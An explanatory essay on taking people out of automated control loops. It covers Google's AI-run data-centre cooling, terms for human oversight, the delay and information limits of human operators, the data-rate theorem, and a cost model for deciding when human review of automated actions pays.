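# Taking people out of automated control loops: less data, faster decisions and the work left to humans

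## Control loops and the people in them

Many machines repeatedly measure something, decide what to do about it, act, and measure again to find out what the action did. Engineers call this cycle a control loop. In some loops, a person has to read the measurement or approve the action before the cycle can continue. Taking people out of the loop means redesigning the system so that it no longer waits for them. Engineers have done this, wholly or in part, in satellites, fighter aircraft, robotaxis, medical screening, data centres and AI coding agents, mostly because people are slower than machines and can take in only so much information at once. But the person is often there to catch mistakes, so removing them can also remove a safeguard. Whether it does depends a lot on what that person was doing.

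### A thermostat and a data centre

A household thermostat is one of the simplest control loops. A thermometer measures the room temperature, and a switch compares it with the temperature someone has chosen and turns the heating on if the room is too cold. As the room warms up, the thermometer registers the change, and eventually the switch turns the heating off. Engineers call this a closed loop because the sensor measures the effect of the loop's own action.

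Nobody approves anything in this loop, but a person picked the temperature and may change it on a cold evening. The system therefore has two loops, a fast one through the thermometer and the boiler, and a slow one through the person, who turns the dial when they are uncomfortable. People who say that a human has left the loop usually mean the fast one.

Cooling Google's data centres is a larger problem, and people used to be part of the fast loop. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that Google and DeepMind, its AI research company, built in 2016 to recommend ways to save energy. The recommendations had no effect until staff read them and carried them out. This made the operator a human node, which is a point in the loop where information or a decision must pass through a person.

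The operators learned some things from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. But carrying out its recommendations took too much of their effort and supervision, according to a company blog post quoted in MediaPost's *Google Lets AI Run Data Cooling System For Search, Gmail, YouTube*.

In August 2018 Google announced that the AI now controlled the cooling directly, with operators supervising. The technology news site ITWeb reported that every five minutes the system takes a snapshot from thousands of sensors and feeds it to neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from data. The networks predict how different combinations of actions would change future energy use. The system then picks the combination that uses the least energy while meeting a set of safety constraints, and sends it to the data centre. According to MediaPost, the system checks each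 action against a list of constraints set by the operators, and the local control system then checks the instruction against its own constraints.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy have named the positions a person can hold, and War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* defines them clearly. A person is *in the loop* if the machine does its part and then waits for the person to decide or approve. The Google operators of 2016 were in the loop. A person is *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, which is roughly where the operators stood after 2018. A person is *out of the loop* if the machine acts and nobody can intervene before the action takes effect. Google would have taken its operators out of the loop if it had left no one who could stop an instruction in time.

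Just Security, a forum on law and security policy, treats a machine's complexity as separate from a person's control over it. The two cooling examples support this distinction. A thermostat in an empty house runs with no one in the loop, though it's barely more sophisticated than a light switch, while people watch the data-centre system, which uses neural networks.

The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is less firm than the definitions suggest, because it depends on how much time a person has to intervene. Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against missiles, has been at sea since 1980. In its automatic mode it searches, tracks, fires and assesses the result with no human input, although a person switches the mode on and off. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) places people on the loop in automated defences against missiles and rockets. But a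 missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react (Saxton, 2026, *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*), and no human can decide on each shot in that time. A sailor who can switch Phalanx off is therefore on the loop for the engagement as a whole but out of it for any single shot. An operator watching a cooling plant that gets new instructions every five minutes has a much better claim to be on the loop.

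### Less data, or fewer decisions

Designers who remove a human node may be seeking data compression or decision compression, which are easy to confuse. Data compression here means passing on only the sensor data the decision needs and discarding or holding back the rest. Decision compression means shortening the time from sensing to acting, or asking people to make fewer decisions.

The cooling system has a lot of decision compression. It takes a snapshot every five minutes, so an operator who had to approve each set of actions would face 288 approvals a day. Under direct control, the operator approves none. The data hardly shrinks, because thousands of sensor readings still go to the neural networks in every cycle.

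Remotely driven robots can send less data while keeping a person in the control loop. A robot that maps its surroundings in dense three-dimensional detail produces more data than a wireless link can carry in real time, so its electronics condense the data before transmission. The operator still makes every driving decision.

Sometimes the savings do come together. Schaffner (2016), in *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems*, compares three ways of watching over a house:

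- A guard takes in everything that can be seen, heard or smelled, and can report that a car stood across the street from ten until two. The owner needs only a vague wish to know what goes on at home.
- Cameras do away with the full-time guard but record only what is in view. Software can flag movement on the screen easily enough, but then someone has to sort out which images matter.
- Contact sensors on doors and windows produce a handful of open-or-closed signals. These answer such narrow questions that the system can call the emergency services by itself.

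The contact sensors remove nearly all of the data and nearly all of the human decisions. Reducing the data didn't require removing the decisions, since the same door switch could ring the owner's phone and let the owner decide whether to call the police. Schaffner's comparison is an illustration with no measurements behind it, but it shows a drawback of the contact sensors, which can't detect the parked car and require the owner to work out beforehand which questions are worth asking.

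The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Dropping an approval step won't help with a narrow radio link if the raw data still has to travel over it, and smaller files won't clear operators' backlog of approvals.

### Four functions, each automated to its own degree

In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop are three positions on a single scale of automation. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, introduced a finer scale with ten levels.

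At level one the person does everything. Over the next few levels the computer offers options, narrows them down, and then suggests a single one. At level five the person is "in the loop", and the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level six the person is "on the loop", and the computer goes ahead unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level seven up the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level ten it acts without regard to people.

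The scale became very influential, and Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously others had taken the levels. One weakness is that the scale describes a whole system with a single number. Critics also object that more automation on such a scale always means less human control, though a designer might want a lot of both.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a single number can't describe the whole system. One hospital might have a nurse type in a patient's symptoms and a program assign the priority. Another might have a program analyse a scan and a doctor make the decision. Both could say they have a human in the loop, although the nurse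 supplies information and the doctor decides.

Here is the Google case laid out by function:

| Function | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Sensors | Sensors, read every five minutes |
| Analysing it | AI system | AI system |
| Deciding | AI recommends, operator decides | AI decides within the operators' constraints |
| Acting | Operator carries out the change | Local control system checks the instruction and applies it |

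Only the work in the last two rows, deciding and acting, passed from people to machines. Machines were already doing the sensing and the analysis, so "Google removed the human from the cooling loop" is shorthand for this narrower change.

Google could also have chosen an option in between, level five on the old scale, by letting operators approve each recommendation with one click and having the machinery do the rest. Operators would still have made each decision but no longer carried it out. This might have resolved much of the complaint about effort, although they would have had to give 288 approvals a day, so it is understandable that a company would go further.

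So a proposal to remove "the human" is incomplete until it names the function to be removed from human control. Scharre and Horowitz, quoted by Schaffner, ask designers "which tasks are being automated and which does the human retain?" Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. The remaining tasks can be harder than the automated ones, which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. An automated system may also act in ways that the people around it don't expect.

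### The trouble with the word "loop"

Some researchers want to drop most of this vocabulary. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that "human in the loop" has become a way to make AI systems sound safe, much as greenwashing makes products sound clean.

Part of the argument is that the phrase "in the loop" mixes up two kinds of loop. A colleague who keeps you in the loop gives you information and normally doesn't expect you to do anything. In a control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machinery, normally changing what it does. Someone who merely receives reports is in the loop in the colleague's sense, but readers may assume that this person is in control.

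They also deny that most decision systems contain a loop. A thermostat has one because the warmed air reaches the thermometer. A program that helps decide on loans draws information from many places, and its decision doesn't routinely flow back to them. If there is no loop, the phrase "in the loop" doesn't describe where the person sits or what they do.

Wilson and colleagues note that some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". An organisation that adds a reviewer with little real influence may therefore leave people with less legal protection than if it had added no one. Adding a person also doesn't reliably improve the decisions. The paper cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which combinations of people and AI did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The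 losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains.

The objection about the missing return path seems right for loan decisions and similar cases, but weaker for much of what engineers automate. A cooling plant is literally a loop, and so is an AI coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests and reads the results. Wilson and colleagues themselves accept the term for remotely supervised robots, where Sheridan's diagrams show a real circuit with a person in it. The objection about vagueness is harder to answer, because even where there is a real loop, saying "a human is in it" leaves out what the human sees and whether anything they do makes a difference.

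The sensible response is to keep the word but always state which loop is meant, which function the person performs in it, and what the person can still change. For Google after 2018, the loop is the five-minute cooling cycle. People no longer decide or act in it, but they can still change the safety constraints and the operating boundaries. Saxton, who has worked in defence and operational technology, asks similar questions, and also asks whether there is time to intervene and whether an override actually exists.

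The question of what a person can still change also applies to people who do their work before the loop starts. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that as military systems gain autonomy, human judgment moves "upstream" into design and authorization. In their view, deliberation at the point of action is lost, and responsibility can spread so thinly across designers and commanders that nobody clearly holds it. Their essay presents no data, but it identifies a real difference between kinds of upstream control.

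Saxton describes drones, built for use in Ukraine, that wait under cover inside a defined area and strike whatever advances into it. Their developer calls the human role "front-loaded", meaning that someone sets the drones' behaviour and then lets them run. The drones receive no signal, so nobody can jam them or, presumably, call them back.

Google's operators also do much of their work in advance by setting limits, but they can change those limits while the plant is running. They are still part of the system, in a slower loop around the fast one, like the person who adjusts the thermostat. In 2016, an operator who misjudged a recommendation made one bad change to the equipment. Now a badly chosen limit applies in every five-minute cycle until someone corrects it.

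## What a person costs in time and information

An engineer deciding whether to keep an operator in a control loop can first measure how much time and data the operator needs. The engineer logs when each request reaches the operator and when the decision comes back, then compares the gap with the longest delay the loop can tolerate. The engineer also compares the amount of data the system must send for the operator to decide with the amount in the decision itself. These measurements don't show how good the operator's decisions are, so a long delay or a large amount of data isn't enough reason to remove the operator.

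### Why delay makes a loop unstable

A feedback loop corrects errors. If a correction comes late, the error may already have shrunk or reversed. Someone in a shower with a long pipe turns the tap towards hot, feels no change, turns it further and gets scalded. They then turn it too far the other way for the same reason. The temperature keeps swinging, although each turn seemed sensible at the time.

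Engineers work out how much delay is too much by treating the error as a wave. A prompt correction is the wave's mirror image and cancels it. Delay shifts the correction later, and after a shift of half a cycle, or 180 degrees, the correction's peaks line up with the error's peaks and make the error bigger.

Two quantities determine when this becomes dangerous. The *crossover frequency* is the frequency at which a signal that has gone once round the loop comes back the same size as it started. Faster signals usually come back weaker, so they die out even if the timing is bad. The *phase margin* is how much more lag the loop could take at the crossover frequency before reaching 180 degrees. Since a delay of τ seconds shifts a wave of ω radians per second by ωτ radians, the limit is

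largest tolerable extra delay = phase margin (radians) ÷ crossover frequency (radians per second)

A loop with a phase margin of 60 degrees (1.05 radians) and a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second can tolerate about 0.52 seconds (1.05 ÷ 2) of extra delay. At that delay it swings back and forth without settling, and with more delay the swings grow, so a careful designer would stay well below the limit. This calculation assumes that the loop is roughly linear, meaning that doubling the error doubles the response, and that it has only one crossover frequency.

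With the same margin, a loop ten times faster tolerates 0.05 seconds of delay, while a very slow loop with a crossover of 0.001 radians per second tolerates about 17 minutes. A person might easily be quick enough for the slow loop. At Google's data centres, the reported problem was the effort required of operators, not their delay.

### How long people take

The fastest useful human response is to press a button when something appears. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) tested 1,469 people and found an average reaction time of 0.231 seconds, or 0.213 after subtracting equipment delays. In the example loop, a delay of 0.213 seconds uses up 24 of the 60 degrees of margin.

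Choosing between responses takes longer. The Hick-Hyman law gives the average time as

T = a + b log₂ n

where n is the number of equally likely options, a is the time for everything except choosing, and b is the extra time per bit. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so four options make two bits and eight make three. The psychologist William Hick had people respond to between two and ten lamps, and Ray Hyman repeated the work with the choices measured in bits. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the resulting rate at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. Each doubling of the options therefore adds about a fifth of a second.

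If a is also about 0.2 seconds, a choice among four options should take about 0.6 seconds. Two large studies of four-way choices, cited in *Age-related slowing of response selection and production*, found averages of 0.556 and 0.728 seconds. Either delay would use up the example loop's whole margin. Both averages come from laboratory tests in which people were waiting for the signal and had nothing to read or think about.

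Taking over from automation is much slower. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles about drivers who must resume control when an automated car reaches its limits. In one set of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the car's request to start deliberately steering or braking, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The distribution has a long tail of slow drivers, so a system designed around the average will give many of them too little time.

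A person also needs time after first touching the controls. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took 3.12 seconds on average to press the takeover button and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle.

The phase-margin formula applies to a delay that recurs in every cycle, but a takeover happens once, so its delay should be compared with the time left before something goes wrong. In tests reported in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars gave warnings only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. A driver relying on such a warning is nominally in charge but has almost no chance of acting in time.

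More warning helps only up to a point. Studies cited in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* found that drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning, reacted most safely with seven, and understood the situation best with 16 to 30. Liang and colleagues caution that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

An engineer should time an operator under working conditions and record the slowest responses as well as the average. The log should include how long each request waits in a queue, which depends on staffing.

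### How much information a person passes on

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, counting only differences in action that matter to the task. In typing, for example, how hard someone hits the keys doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives about 10 bits per second.

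To check whether slow fingers explain the low figure, they looked at competitors who inspect a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so a competitor who takes one in during 5.5 seconds of inspection absorbs 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. Here are some of their other estimates:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
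| Choosing which lamp to respond to | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

One cone cell in the eye can transmit about 270 bits per second, according to one measurement. At that rate, the six million cones in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. By this estimate, the senses take in roughly 100 million times as much information as behaviour expresses.

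The figure of about 10 bits per second is rough, since some entries in the table are four or five times higher. It also depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites figures for speech of about 39 bits per second measured by its sounds but about 13 measured by its words. Still, a factor of five makes little difference to a ratio of 100 million.

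A more serious objection is that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing human posture alone takes about 465 bits per second, using 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, sampled ten times a second. This figure is probably too high because the calculation treats every combination of positions as equally likely, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact number.

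Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, offers a way to reconcile the two views. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few high-level choices a second, such as which face to turn, and the 10 bits per second measure these choices. The grip, finger movements and corrections by touch involve far more detail, but trained reflexes and the body handle them. Jiang adds that people might have a faster internal stream of plans that these tests don't detect, but leaves its size open.

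The low figure applies to someone approving requests at a screen, because approving is a conscious choice, and Sauerbrei himself accepts the figure for conscious tasks. It applies less well to a pilot or a driver, who constantly makes small corrections by hand.

Someone who approves requests may supply much less than 10 bits. An operator who approves 95 of every 100 requests supplies only about 0.29 bits per decision on average, because the answer is so predictable. If the operator needs high-definition video to decide, the link has to carry about 5 million bits per second. The few refusals may still justify the link, since bits measure how surprising a decision is, not how much harm it prevents.

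### What this means for displays

At 10 bits per second, a person would need about 33 hours to absorb an image of 1.2 million bits. In practice, people pick out a few things and miss the rest, so a display built for a person has to help them choose what to look at.

Zheng and Meister draw this lesson from implants that send camera images to the retinas of blind people. After decades of work, all the patients remain legally blind. They suggest having a computer recognise the objects and people in view and say their names aloud, since the names carry only a few bits per second.

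Control rooms can apply the same principle. In *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, Cowen and Williams (2021) argue that military displays should present the information a task needs, so that the operator doesn't have to gather it from separate sources. They describe a ship-defence display that showed completed, current and upcoming tasks as icons. The paper is an opinion essay with no measurements, but its advice is consistent with the laboratory results.

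Experiments have roughly measured how much information people can take from a single signal when they have nothing to compare it with. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* reports that people managed about 2.5 bits across many studies, or about six distinguishable levels. An alarm with twenty shades of red would therefore use far more shades than people could reliably identify.

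Software that filters data for an operator makes part of the decision by choosing what to show. If it leaves out the one unusual reading that matters, an operator who sees only the summary will probably approve the action. The log may then record a human decision even though the operator never had the evidence needed to refuse.

### How few bits control needs

If no person has to see the scene, the system doesn't need to send a picture of it. Several groups of control theorists, including Tatikonda and Mitter, and Nair and Evans, have worked out how little data is enough. Their result is called the data-rate theorem.

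The theorem uses *eigenvalues*, which are the factors by which errors along a system's natural directions multiply in each time step if nothing corrects them. An eigenvalue of 0.8 means that an error shrinks by itself. An eigenvalue of magnitude greater than 1 is unstable, because the error grows. As *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) states the theorem, the smallest sufficient capacity is the sum of the logarithms of the unstable eigenvalues. To leave room for disturbances, the bits sent in each step, R, must exceed that sum:

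R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, adding up only the unstable eigenvalues λᵢ

In a chemical reactor where heat speeds up the reaction, any departure from the target temperature might grow by half in each step. The system's single eigenvalue is then 1.5, and log₂ 1.5 is about 0.58, so one bit per step should be enough to stabilize it. Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, describe a scheme that does this by sending only whether the error is positive or negative.

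Suppose the controller knows that the temperature is within 10 degrees of the target, and that disturbances can add at most 1 degree per step. The scheme then works like this:

1. The sensor sends "too hot", so the error lies between 0 and 10 degrees.
2. By the next step, that error would grow to between 0 and 15 degrees.
3. The controller cools the reactor by 7.5 degrees, the middle of that range, which leaves an error of at most 7.5 degrees either way.
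4. A disturbance may add 1 degree, so the temperature is now within 8.5 degrees of the target.

The next rounds bring the limit down to about 7.4 and then 6.5 degrees, and it eventually settles at 4. The scheme would fail if errors doubled in each step, because one bit would then only equal the theorem's sum, and the rate has to exceed it. Halving the range would undo the doubling, but disturbances would still widen the range by a degree each time.

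A reactor can be stable but poorly controlled, and 4 degrees may be too much. Sending four bits per step, enough to divide the range into 16 parts, lowers the limit to about 1.1 degrees. Even unlimited data couldn't guarantee better than 1 degree, because a disturbance can always arrive before the controller corrects it. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from the first few bits.

Deciding needs so few bits because most of the scene is irrelevant to the decision. A camera image of the reactor might contain a million bits about pipes, paint and shadows, and reconstructing the scene would require them all. The controller needs only enough bits to keep growing errors in check, and errors that die out by themselves add nothing to the theorem's minimum. But that minimum applies only to data sent over the link. If the "too hot" bit comes from a camera, a computer at the camera's end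 still has to process the whole image, as on satellites that send down results instead of pictures.

### Delay and data rate together

If the reactor takes ten steps a second, it needs 10 bits per second, which is Zheng and Meister's figure for a person. A person still couldn't do the job, because someone who takes at least 0.2 seconds to respond to a new reading is at least two steps behind. Typists manage ten keystrokes a second because they can read ahead.

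Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures*, put delay and data rate into one formula. They model steering along a trail, where an error stays the same size until someone corrects it. The worst error, measured in multiples of the largest disturbance, is at least

max(0, T) + 1 / (2ᴿ − 1)

where T is the delay in steps and R is the number of bits per step. With a delay of five steps and three bits, the worst error is at least 5.14. Doubling the data to six bits lowers this only to 5.02, while cutting the delay to two steps lowers it to 2.14. Once a loop has a few bits per step, a designer gains much more by reducing delay than by sending more data.

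The researchers compared the model with a driving game in which players used a steering wheel to follow a winding trail on a screen. They added a delay, made the steering coarser, or did both. The error with both was roughly the sum of the separate errors, as the formula predicts, though the comparison included only four players.

T in the formula is the delay minus any advance warning. A cyclist who sees a bend coming can plan for it, but has to handle an unseen bump by reflex. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) builds on this work and finds that combining slow, accurate planning with fast, rough reflexes works best for the model. People are better suited to the planning layer, where warning can make up for their slowness. Google's operators work in this layer when they set limits for the cooling system.

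### What the theorem assumes

One-bit control of the reactor works only if the controller's model is accurate. The controller uses the factor by which errors grow, 1.5 in this case, to calculate how hard to cool. If the true factor is 2.2, the theorem requires at least 1.14 bits per step, so no one-bit scheme can work. The controller would still calculate that the temperature was within 4 degrees of the target while the actual error kept growing.

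If engineers know the factor only within a range, they have to allow for the worse values. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) calculates bounds on the data rate for this case. It also shows that dividing the range into carefully chosen unequal parts can work at a lower data rate than dividing it into equal parts.

A controller that has no model of the system must learn one first. With the standard approach, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the number of variables in the system's state, according to *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (2025). Learning on a live unstable system is risky because an error that grows by half at each step becomes more than 3,000 times larger after 20 uncontrolled steps.

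The worked example also assumed that no disturbance exceeds 1 degree. If disturbances have no upper limit, one will eventually be too large for a scheme with a fixed range, and the scheme will never recover. Kostina and colleagues have the sensor occasionally use its one bit to report whether the temperature is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller widens the range until it includes the temperature again. This still takes only one bit per step, but errors can be large in the meantime. *Input-to-state stabilization of linear systems under data-rate constraints* (2026) treats disturbances with no known bound and uses a condition that generally demands more than the theoretical minimum.

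The simple theorem also assumes that every message arrives intact. On a noisy link, the average data rate isn't enough to guarantee stability, because a mistake about a growing error gets worse until a later message corrects it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each unstable eigenvalue requires its own reliable stream of messages. The simple theorem also assumes that the system is linear. In a nonlinear system, holding the state near one point can need a different data rate from recovering from any starting point.

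Real systems rarely meet all these conditions, so the theorem's minimum is better treated as a lower bound than as a design target. The most worrying failures are those the model leaves out. The reactor's sensor sends the same "too hot" bit whether the reaction is running slightly fast or the building is on fire, and the controller cools the reactor in both cases. A person watching the camera would notice the fire, and a program that received the images might too, but neither could identify the fire from the one bit alone.

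## Deciding which decisions can run without a person

Speed and small amounts of data are only part of the case for removing a person. An engineer can ask five questions about each decision in the loop, in this order:

1. Is there time for a person to decide?
2. How well defined is the question the system has to answer?
3. Can someone undo a wrong action before it does lasting harm?
4. Can engineers measure how often the system goes wrong before they rely on it?
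5. Does the person catch errors that the machine misses?

The early questions are easy to answer, and the first needs only a log of response times. The last usually takes an experiment. The questions have to be answered separately for each decision. A hospital might let software choose which scans get a second reader but leave a doctor to decide which patients to call back.

### Is there time for a person?

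If operators respond more slowly than the control loop allows, they can't act as a safeguard by approving each action, however good their judgment is. But their slowness isn't evidence that the automated decisions will be good.

Schaffner points out that the automated missile defences of 2016, which left people no time to approve each shot, were a special case because they worked for short periods against predictable targets. If a person has no time to decide and the question is vague, designers can slow the process down, limit what the machine may do, or leave the job undone. A self-driving car, for example, slows the process down by braking when its software has low confidence.

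### How well defined is the question?

Schaffner's main proposal is a measure called the understanding-to-data ratio (UDR), which compares how precisely people have defined what they want to know with how much data the system collects to find it out. It is modelled on the signal-to-noise ratio, which compares a wanted signal with interference. A vague question such as "What is going on at this address?" gives a low ratio, and a narrower one such as "Is there a vehicle at this address?" gives a higher ratio. When the ratio is high, a few specific readings nearly answer the question, and Schaffner argues that these operations need people least.

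Two military examples show the contrast:

| | Missile-defence radar | Video from a surveillance drone |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is a missile coming towards us? | What is happening down there, and does it matter? |
| Data | A few radar returns | Perhaps 30 images a second, and sometimes other sensors |
| Targets | Defined in advance | Almost any object or event, often unknown in advance |
| Setting | A ship or base under attack | Regions around the world |
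| UDR | High | Low |

The radar can work from so little data because its designers decided in advance that an object moving at a certain speed, on a certain path, in a certain place, counts as a threat. A few returns are then enough to launch an interceptor. Nobody can write such rules for the drone, because nobody knows beforehand what will matter. Bad weather, turbulence, changing angles and half-hidden objects make its images even harder to interpret.

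The radar has the same weakness as the reactor's one-bit sensor, because a friendly aircraft flying like a missile would produce much the same returns. A high UDR makes a decision easy to automate as long as the situation is the one the designers anticipated.

The ratio depends on the job a system is doing, so the same equipment can score high or low. Schaffner gives the example of home cameras that should send an alert when a package arrives. Whether a package has arrived is a much narrower question than "what happened today?", but the owner still has to work out whether couriers use the front door, the side door or the mailbox, and then point a camera at each. More data doesn't help unless it makes the question clearer. Schaffner expects this to surprise people who see automation as the solution to having too much data.

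The UDR has no units. Schaffner suggests ways to measure data, such as counting the types of reading, but admits that understanding is hard to define or measure. An engineer can therefore use the ratio to rank two operations but can't calculate a value above which automation is safe. The ratio also doesn't reflect the consequences of a wrong answer, so a window sensor that calls the police and a radar that launches a missile could both score high.

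### What machines could not do in 2016

Schaffner supported the argument with several claims about the limits of machines, and some of these are now out of date.

Language models now work from descriptions in ordinary words, although the management scholar John Sterman claimed that computer models can't deal with factors that lack numerical data or lie outside their builders' expertise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews research on AI in medical diagnosis, including a randomised trial that used open-ended written cases. In that trial, OpenAI's GPT-4, a 2023 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 92% by itself, while doctors working without it scored 74%.

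Neural networks learn from examples, so they can work where nobody can state the constraints. Software has recognised dogs for years, although nobody has written down a full set of rules for doing so. This conflicts with Schaffner's description of AI as a search through possibilities defined by rigid constraints, which would make it useless for such tasks.

Schaffner accepted that self-driving cars might become common, but wrote that they would not understand or explain what they saw, or decide which parts of a scene deserved a closer look. Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. General-purpose AI models can describe a video, answer unanticipated questions about it, and enlarge the part of an image that seems important. Machines can now have these abilities, although a particular car may lack them.

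The broadest claim was that AI could not begin to make sense of human behaviour in open-ended settings, then or in the foreseeable future. A footnote dismissed forecasts of major advances within 10 to 20 years as "grandiose", but ten years later those advances have come.

The advice to define the question has lasted better. People still have to decide what they want to know, and a vague question is hard to test because nobody can list the right answers in advance. A low UDR used to suggest that a machine couldn't do the job, but it's now a better guide to how hard it will be to test how well the machine does it.

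### Can someone undo a wrong action?

An error is reversible in practice only if someone notices and corrects it soon enough:

time to notice + time to correct < time until lasting harm

Google's cooling system issues new instructions every five minutes, so it can soon replace a setting that wastes a little energy. A setting that could destroy equipment within a minute should not be left to the system alone, even though it uses the same pumps and fans, because the damage could happen before the next instruction.

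Designers can often change an action so that it can run without a person's approval. A bank can hold a payment for a day before sending it. A program can move deleted files to a folder and erase them a month later. A company can release new software to 1% of its customers first. These measures put a person on the loop without requiring approval each time, but they work only if someone, or another program, checks during the extra time.

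The same decision can also go wrong in two ways, one reversible and the other not. If a breast-screening clinic calls back a healthy woman, she has a worrying wait and needless tests, but the tests usually correct the mistake. If it misses a cancer, the tumour may grow for two years before her next appointment. Designers can automate only the outcome whose errors are reversible, for example by letting software call women back but leaving a doctor to give the all-clear.

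### Can engineers test it beforehand?

When a system answers a narrow question, people can measure its errors before relying on it. Sánchez describes a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, with no specialist checking its reading at the clinic. In 900 people, the software detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It met targets the researchers had set in advance with the US medical regulator. The software still missed about one case in eight, but doctors and regulators knew this before deciding whether to accept it.

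Rare errors take far more tests to detect than common ones. If a system does something harmful with probability p, the chance of seeing no harm in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So an engineer who sees no harm in n tests can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a system causes harm less than once in 10,000 actions takes about 30,000 tests without a failure.

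The tests also have to resemble the real work. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers checked a sepsis-prediction model that hospitals were already using, its area under the curve was only 0.63. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model would assign the higher risk to the patient with sepsis 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The staff using the model hadn't noticed how weak it was.

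Schaffner quotes software safety expert Nancy Leveson's warning that engineers who remove people from critical loops are relying on programmers to foresee every eventuality. Testing has the same weakness, because testers tend to include the situations they have thought of. This is a good reason to keep a person in the loop wherever conditions change often, if that person would notice the change.

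### When review pays for itself

The answers so far can go into a simple calculation of whether a person should review each action. It needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that a proposed action is harmful.
- c is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks.
- L is the loss from a harmful action that goes ahead.
- k is the cost of reviewing one action, including any delay.
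- f is the share of good actions that the reviewer wrongly blocks.
- B is the cost of wrongly blocking a good action.

Without review, the average loss per action is p·L. With review, the company pays k every time, still suffers the harmful actions that the reviewer misses, and loses something on the good ones that the reviewer blocks. The average cost is then

k + p·(1 − c)·L + (1 − p)·f·B

Review pays when this is less than p·L. Subtracting p·(1 − c)·L from both sides leaves the break-even rule:

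p·c·L > k + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the right side is the cost of the reviewer's time plus the harm caused by the reviewer's mistakes.

Suppose a company's software pays invoices, and 2 in every 1,000 payments it proposes are fraudulent or duplicated. Each bad payment costs £5,000. A clerk who checks every payment catches 60% of the bad ones, and each check costs £1.50. The clerk also wrongly blocks 2% of the good payments, each of which costs £40 in late fees and phone calls.

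The clerk prevents 0.002 × 0.6 × £5,000 = £6.00 of harm per payment. The review costs £1.50 + 0.998 × 0.02 × £40 = £2.30. Checking every payment therefore saves £3.70 on average. The answer changes easily:

| Invented case | Harm prevented per payment | Cost of review per payment | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | £6.00 | £2.30 | Yes |
| Software improves to 1 bad payment in 2,000 | £1.50 | £2.30 | No |
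| Clerk catches only 20% of bad payments | £2.00 | £2.30 | No |
| Clerk checks only the riskiest tenth, which contains 90% of the bad payments | £54.00 | £2.29 | Yes |

Checking only the riskiest tenth is the best of these options for the original software. It saves about £5,170 per 1,000 payments, compared with £3,700 for checking them all, because most checks on the safe nine tenths cost more than they save. This works only if the company can tell beforehand which payments are risky.

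Rearranging the rule gives the error rate at which review stops paying:

p = (k + f·B) ÷ (c·L + f·B)

With the original costs and catch rate, this is about 0.00077, or one bad payment in 1,300. To be 95% confident that the software was below that rate, the company would need to test about 3,900 payments and find no bad ones.

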